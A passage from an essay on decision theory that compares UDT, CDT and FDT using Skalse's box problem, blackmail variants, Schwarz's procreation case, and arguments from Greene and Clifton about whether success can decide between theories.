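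If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, that box is empty, so anyone who takes the transparent one does better. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is again empty, so an agent that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as XDT's followers and sometimes better.

Suppose XDT is UDT. A UDT agent reasons that if its procedure returned "opaque", the opaque box would be empty, so it takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. A CDT agent that knows how UDT works can infer from this that the opaque box contains $2,000, so it takes the opaque box.

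The problem seems fair. Skalse points out that someone could set up the boxes without knowing which theory the agent follows. The contents of each box are the same for every agent, and the outcome depends only on which box the agent takes. The CDT agent therefore doesn't have better options than the UDT agent, whereas people sometimes say that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem have better options than agents who take both.

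*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a similar case that looks much more like Newcomb's problem. A predictor simulates an agent that follows TDT and puts a million dollars in box B if the simulated agent takes one box. She doesn't predict what the actual agent will do. TDT's followers take one box, because the simulated agent makes the same choice they do, and get $1 million. Everyone else can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

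We can build a blackmail version in the same way. Suppose the researcher decides whether to threaten any trader by modelling one that follows UDT. If the model pays, he threatens everyone. If it refuses, he holds back nine times out of ten and threatens by mistake the rest of the time. A UDT trader would lose $100 million by paying and an average of $15 million by refusing, so it refuses. A CDT trader, whom nobody has modelled, is also threatened one time in ten, but it pays and loses only $10 million on average. The UDT traders' refusal protects the CDT trader from most threats, and when the researcher threatens it by mistake, it avoids their larger loss by paying.

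UDT therefore doesn't dominate CDT on all fair problems, or even on all fair cases of blackmail. We could add an exception to UDT so that it takes the opaque box in the problem built around it. If outcomes depend only on behaviour, the amended theory does better on that problem and equally well on all others, so it dominates UDT. But Skalse notes that we could then build a new problem around the amended theory. That problem would require another exception, and so on without end. It would be odd to call UDT irrational for lacking an endless list of exceptions for problems that nobody is likely to set up.

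Skalse considers two ways to avoid the conclusion that no theory is best. One is to deny that followers of XDT and followers of another theory face the same problem. They see the same boxes, and each act has the same effects for both. But if the agents know which theories they follow, they have different beliefs about how the opaque box's contents relate to their choices. If two problems are the same only when the agents in them have the same beliefs, these agents face different problems, so neither has outdone the other on the same one.

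This reply also counts against the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. If a CDT agent and an EDT agent both know their own theories, each can predict its own choice in Newcomb's problem and infer what the opaque box contains, so they too have different beliefs before they choose. A defender of UDT who uses this reply to dismiss Skalse's boxes would also have to give up many of the comparisons that favour UDT.

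The other reply is that XDT makes the right choice even though its followers get less. If XDT had recommended the opaque box, they would have got nothing, so $1,000 was the most the theory could get them. This reply is attractive, but it implies that an XDT agent is right to take the transparent box and a CDT agent beside it is right to take the opaque one. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects that this reply is equivalent to saying that the two agents face different problems.

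### Can success decide between theories?

Greene accepts that there may be no theory that does best everywhere. He compares theories within a stated situation, under three conditions: the agent's beliefs match the actual chances, the agent has unlimited time and ability to calculate, and nobody rewards or punishes the agent merely for following a particular theory. The last condition excludes a demon who kills everyone who follows CDT. Greene says that such a demon doesn't count against CDT, just as a poisoner who attacks only patients taking a flu drug doesn't count against the drug.

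Skalse's boxes meet these conditions, because they depend on what XDT recommends and not on whether the agent follows it. Greene can accept this result, because he holds that a rational act is one recommended by a theory that does best in the situation under study, and that different theories can do best in different situations. But to follow his advice, an agent needs a procedure for choosing a theory to suit its situation. A predictor can model that procedure too, so someone could design a version of Skalse's boxes that depends on what it recommends.

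His approach also leaves some doubt about retro blackmail. He starts each comparison when an agent can adopt a theory. If a prediction comes before that, he says, the comparison may measure how well the agent's maker chose, but not how well the agent decides. The comparison is legitimate if the agent's theory was written into its original code, because the theory then affects the researcher's forecast. But if the agent can adopt a theory only once it is running, the theory comes too late to affect the forecast. Without the retro blackmail column, self-modified CDT ties with UDT.

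Schwarz has argued that FDT agents sometimes do worse than CDT agents by the standard FDT's supporters use. In one of his cases, a man has to decide whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the man follows FDT too, he reasons that he would probably not exist if FDT recommended staying childless, so he has children and lives miserably. A CDT agent whose father followed FDT stays childless and has a better life.

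This case has the same form as Skalse's boxes. The father followed FDT whatever theory the son follows, so a son who follows CDT benefits from FDT's recommendation without having to follow it himself. If each father had followed his son's theory, CDT agents, who stay childless, would mostly not have been born, and FDT agents would do better by the son's values. The son's decision feels much the same in both versions, although a different theory does better in each.

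Clifton and a coauthor object more broadly to choosing norms of rationality by asking which ones win. They distinguish several meanings of "winning" and argue that none gives much guidance without further assumptions.

One standard is to avoid strategies that are certain to leave you worse off than some alternative. Arguments of this kind show at most that your choices should look like those of someone with consistent beliefs and preferences, not which beliefs you should have. Suppose one updateless agent expects 10 per cent of blackmailers to be unresponsive and refuses to pay, while another expects 80 per cent and pays. Each follows the best policy by its own prior, so we can't use this standard to choose between them.

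Past success doesn't settle the matter either. An agent that has always refused may have an excellent record because it has met only responsive blackmailers. That record is a good guide only if later blackmailers will resemble the earlier ones, and the agent can't establish this from the record alone. Some methods provably approach the best possible performance in the long run, but these results don't cover an agent that faces one ruinous threat, because, as Clifton and his coauthor point out, they assume that the agent can see how its choices turn out and can try again after a disaster.

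They also warn against mistaking an intuition about how to act for a measure of success. In their example, evidential blackmail, someone may feel strongly that refusing to pay is the winning choice and prefer CDT to EDT for that reason. In the version with termites, payers who receive the letter lose $1,000, while refusers who receive it lose $1,000,000. Payers therefore do better among people who receive the letter, although refusers do better when everyone is counted. The payoffs don't determine which group to count. UDT's supporters count everyone, but that choice is part of their theory, so refusers' better overall result can't serve as independent evidence for it.

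Clifton and his coauthor conclude that we also need principles whose appeal doesn't rest on performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives less weight to more complicated hypotheses. This conflicts with Greene's view less than it seems to, because Greene's comparisons start from a described situation and assume accurate beliefs. Clifton and his coauthor ask how an agent should form its beliefs without that description, as a trader must when it doesn't know what share of blackmailers are unresponsive.

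The post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. It likens the dispute to arguments about the best programming language. The comparison fits when theories are judged across all possible problems, since each theory loses on some of them. But programmers can often show that one language suits a particular task better, and the same is true of decision theories. If an agent will face perfect responsive blackmailers and be judged by its average losses, its designer has a clear reason to make it refuse. The answer is uncertain when the designer doesn't know which blackmailers the agent will meet, or whether they have already settled their own policies by predicting what she will build.
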